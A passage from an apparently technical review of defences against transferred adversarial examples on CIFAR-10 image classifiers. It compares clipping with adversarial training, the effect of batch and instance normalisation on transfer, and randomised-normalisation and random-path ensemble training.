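The direct test would be to train four networks, using ensemble adversarial training, spectral normalisation, both or neither, and then attack each with examples generated on held-out models. Tramèr and colleagues did not test spectral normalisation, and Farnia and colleagues combined it only with adversarial training that used attacks on the network being trained. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try it with PubDef.

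Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues come closest, using ordinary adversarial training on each member of a three-model ensemble. The table combines two of their CIFAR-10 experiments and again gives the share of transferred adversarial examples withstood. DLA is another convolutional architecture.

| Training | ResNet-18 ensemble | DLA ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.3% | 26.7% |
| Clipping | 35.2% | 32.8% |
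| Adversarial training | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Both | 60.9% | 61.2% |

Clipping added 4.9 and 6.1 points without adversarial training, but only 0.8 and 1.6 points with it. The two smaller gains were about as large as the variation between runs. Most of clipping's benefit therefore overlapped with that of adversarial training.

The general description of the tests implies that none of the source models was adversarially trained. Perturbations made on models without adversarial training are usually weak against adversarially trained networks, so the comparison may miss a difference that stronger attacks would reveal. The comparison also can't show how clipping would combine with ensemble adversarial training.

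### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation complicates these experiments because it can undo the effect of clipping on the layer before it. It may also affect transfer directly. In the LOTOS experiments, unclipped ensembles withstood 30.3% of transferred adversarial examples with batch normalisation and 16.4% without it, though the source models probably differed between the two cases as well.

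*Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the TRS upper bound to different normalisation layers. Unlike batch normalisation, instance normalisation computes each channel's mean and standard deviation from the image itself, so it cancels any uniform shift that a perturbation adds to a channel. This removes part of the gradient. With the same weights, scales and standard deviations, instance normalisation therefore has shorter, smoother gradients than batch normalisation and a lower upper bound on transfer.

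However, separately trained networks don't share weights, and an upper bound need not predict which network transfers more. Dong, Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which batch normalisation reduced transfer, although their bound for it is the higher one.

They also measured transfer between adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their normalisation layers. Most networks had about 50% accuracy under white-box attacks and about 70% on perturbations from a network with another kind of normalisation. Different normalisation explains only part of this gap, because Mądry and colleagues had seen a gap of 14 points when the source was an independently trained copy.

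Their defence picks batch or instance normalisation at random in each layer every time the network runs. With 20 such layers, there are about a million paths through the network. During training, they craft each perturbation on one path and use it to train another. This partly decouples the attack from the network, as ensemble adversarial training does. In a version that used only group normalisation, which works on groups of channels, using different paths instead of the same one for both steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.57% to 52.59%.

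The full defence reached 65.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.69% for batch normalisation alone. But it reached only 60.69% under 20-step PGD, even though AutoAttack is a stronger suite of attacks and shouldn't leave accuracy higher. This is probably because AutoAttack finds a perturbation that works on one random path, and the final check runs on another. The main results don't include an attack that averages gradients over many paths, which can find perturbations that work on most of them.

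Cai and colleagues point out that an attacker can partly defeat randomness at test time by averaging, and they use random paths only during training. They give each layer of a network several copies with different weights, train the resulting paths on one another's perturbations with DVERGE's loss, and deploy a single path. They report better robustness than earlier ensemble methods, with less computation to train. The deployed path is the size of an ordinary network, and it shares many of its weights with the paths whose perturbations it learned from.
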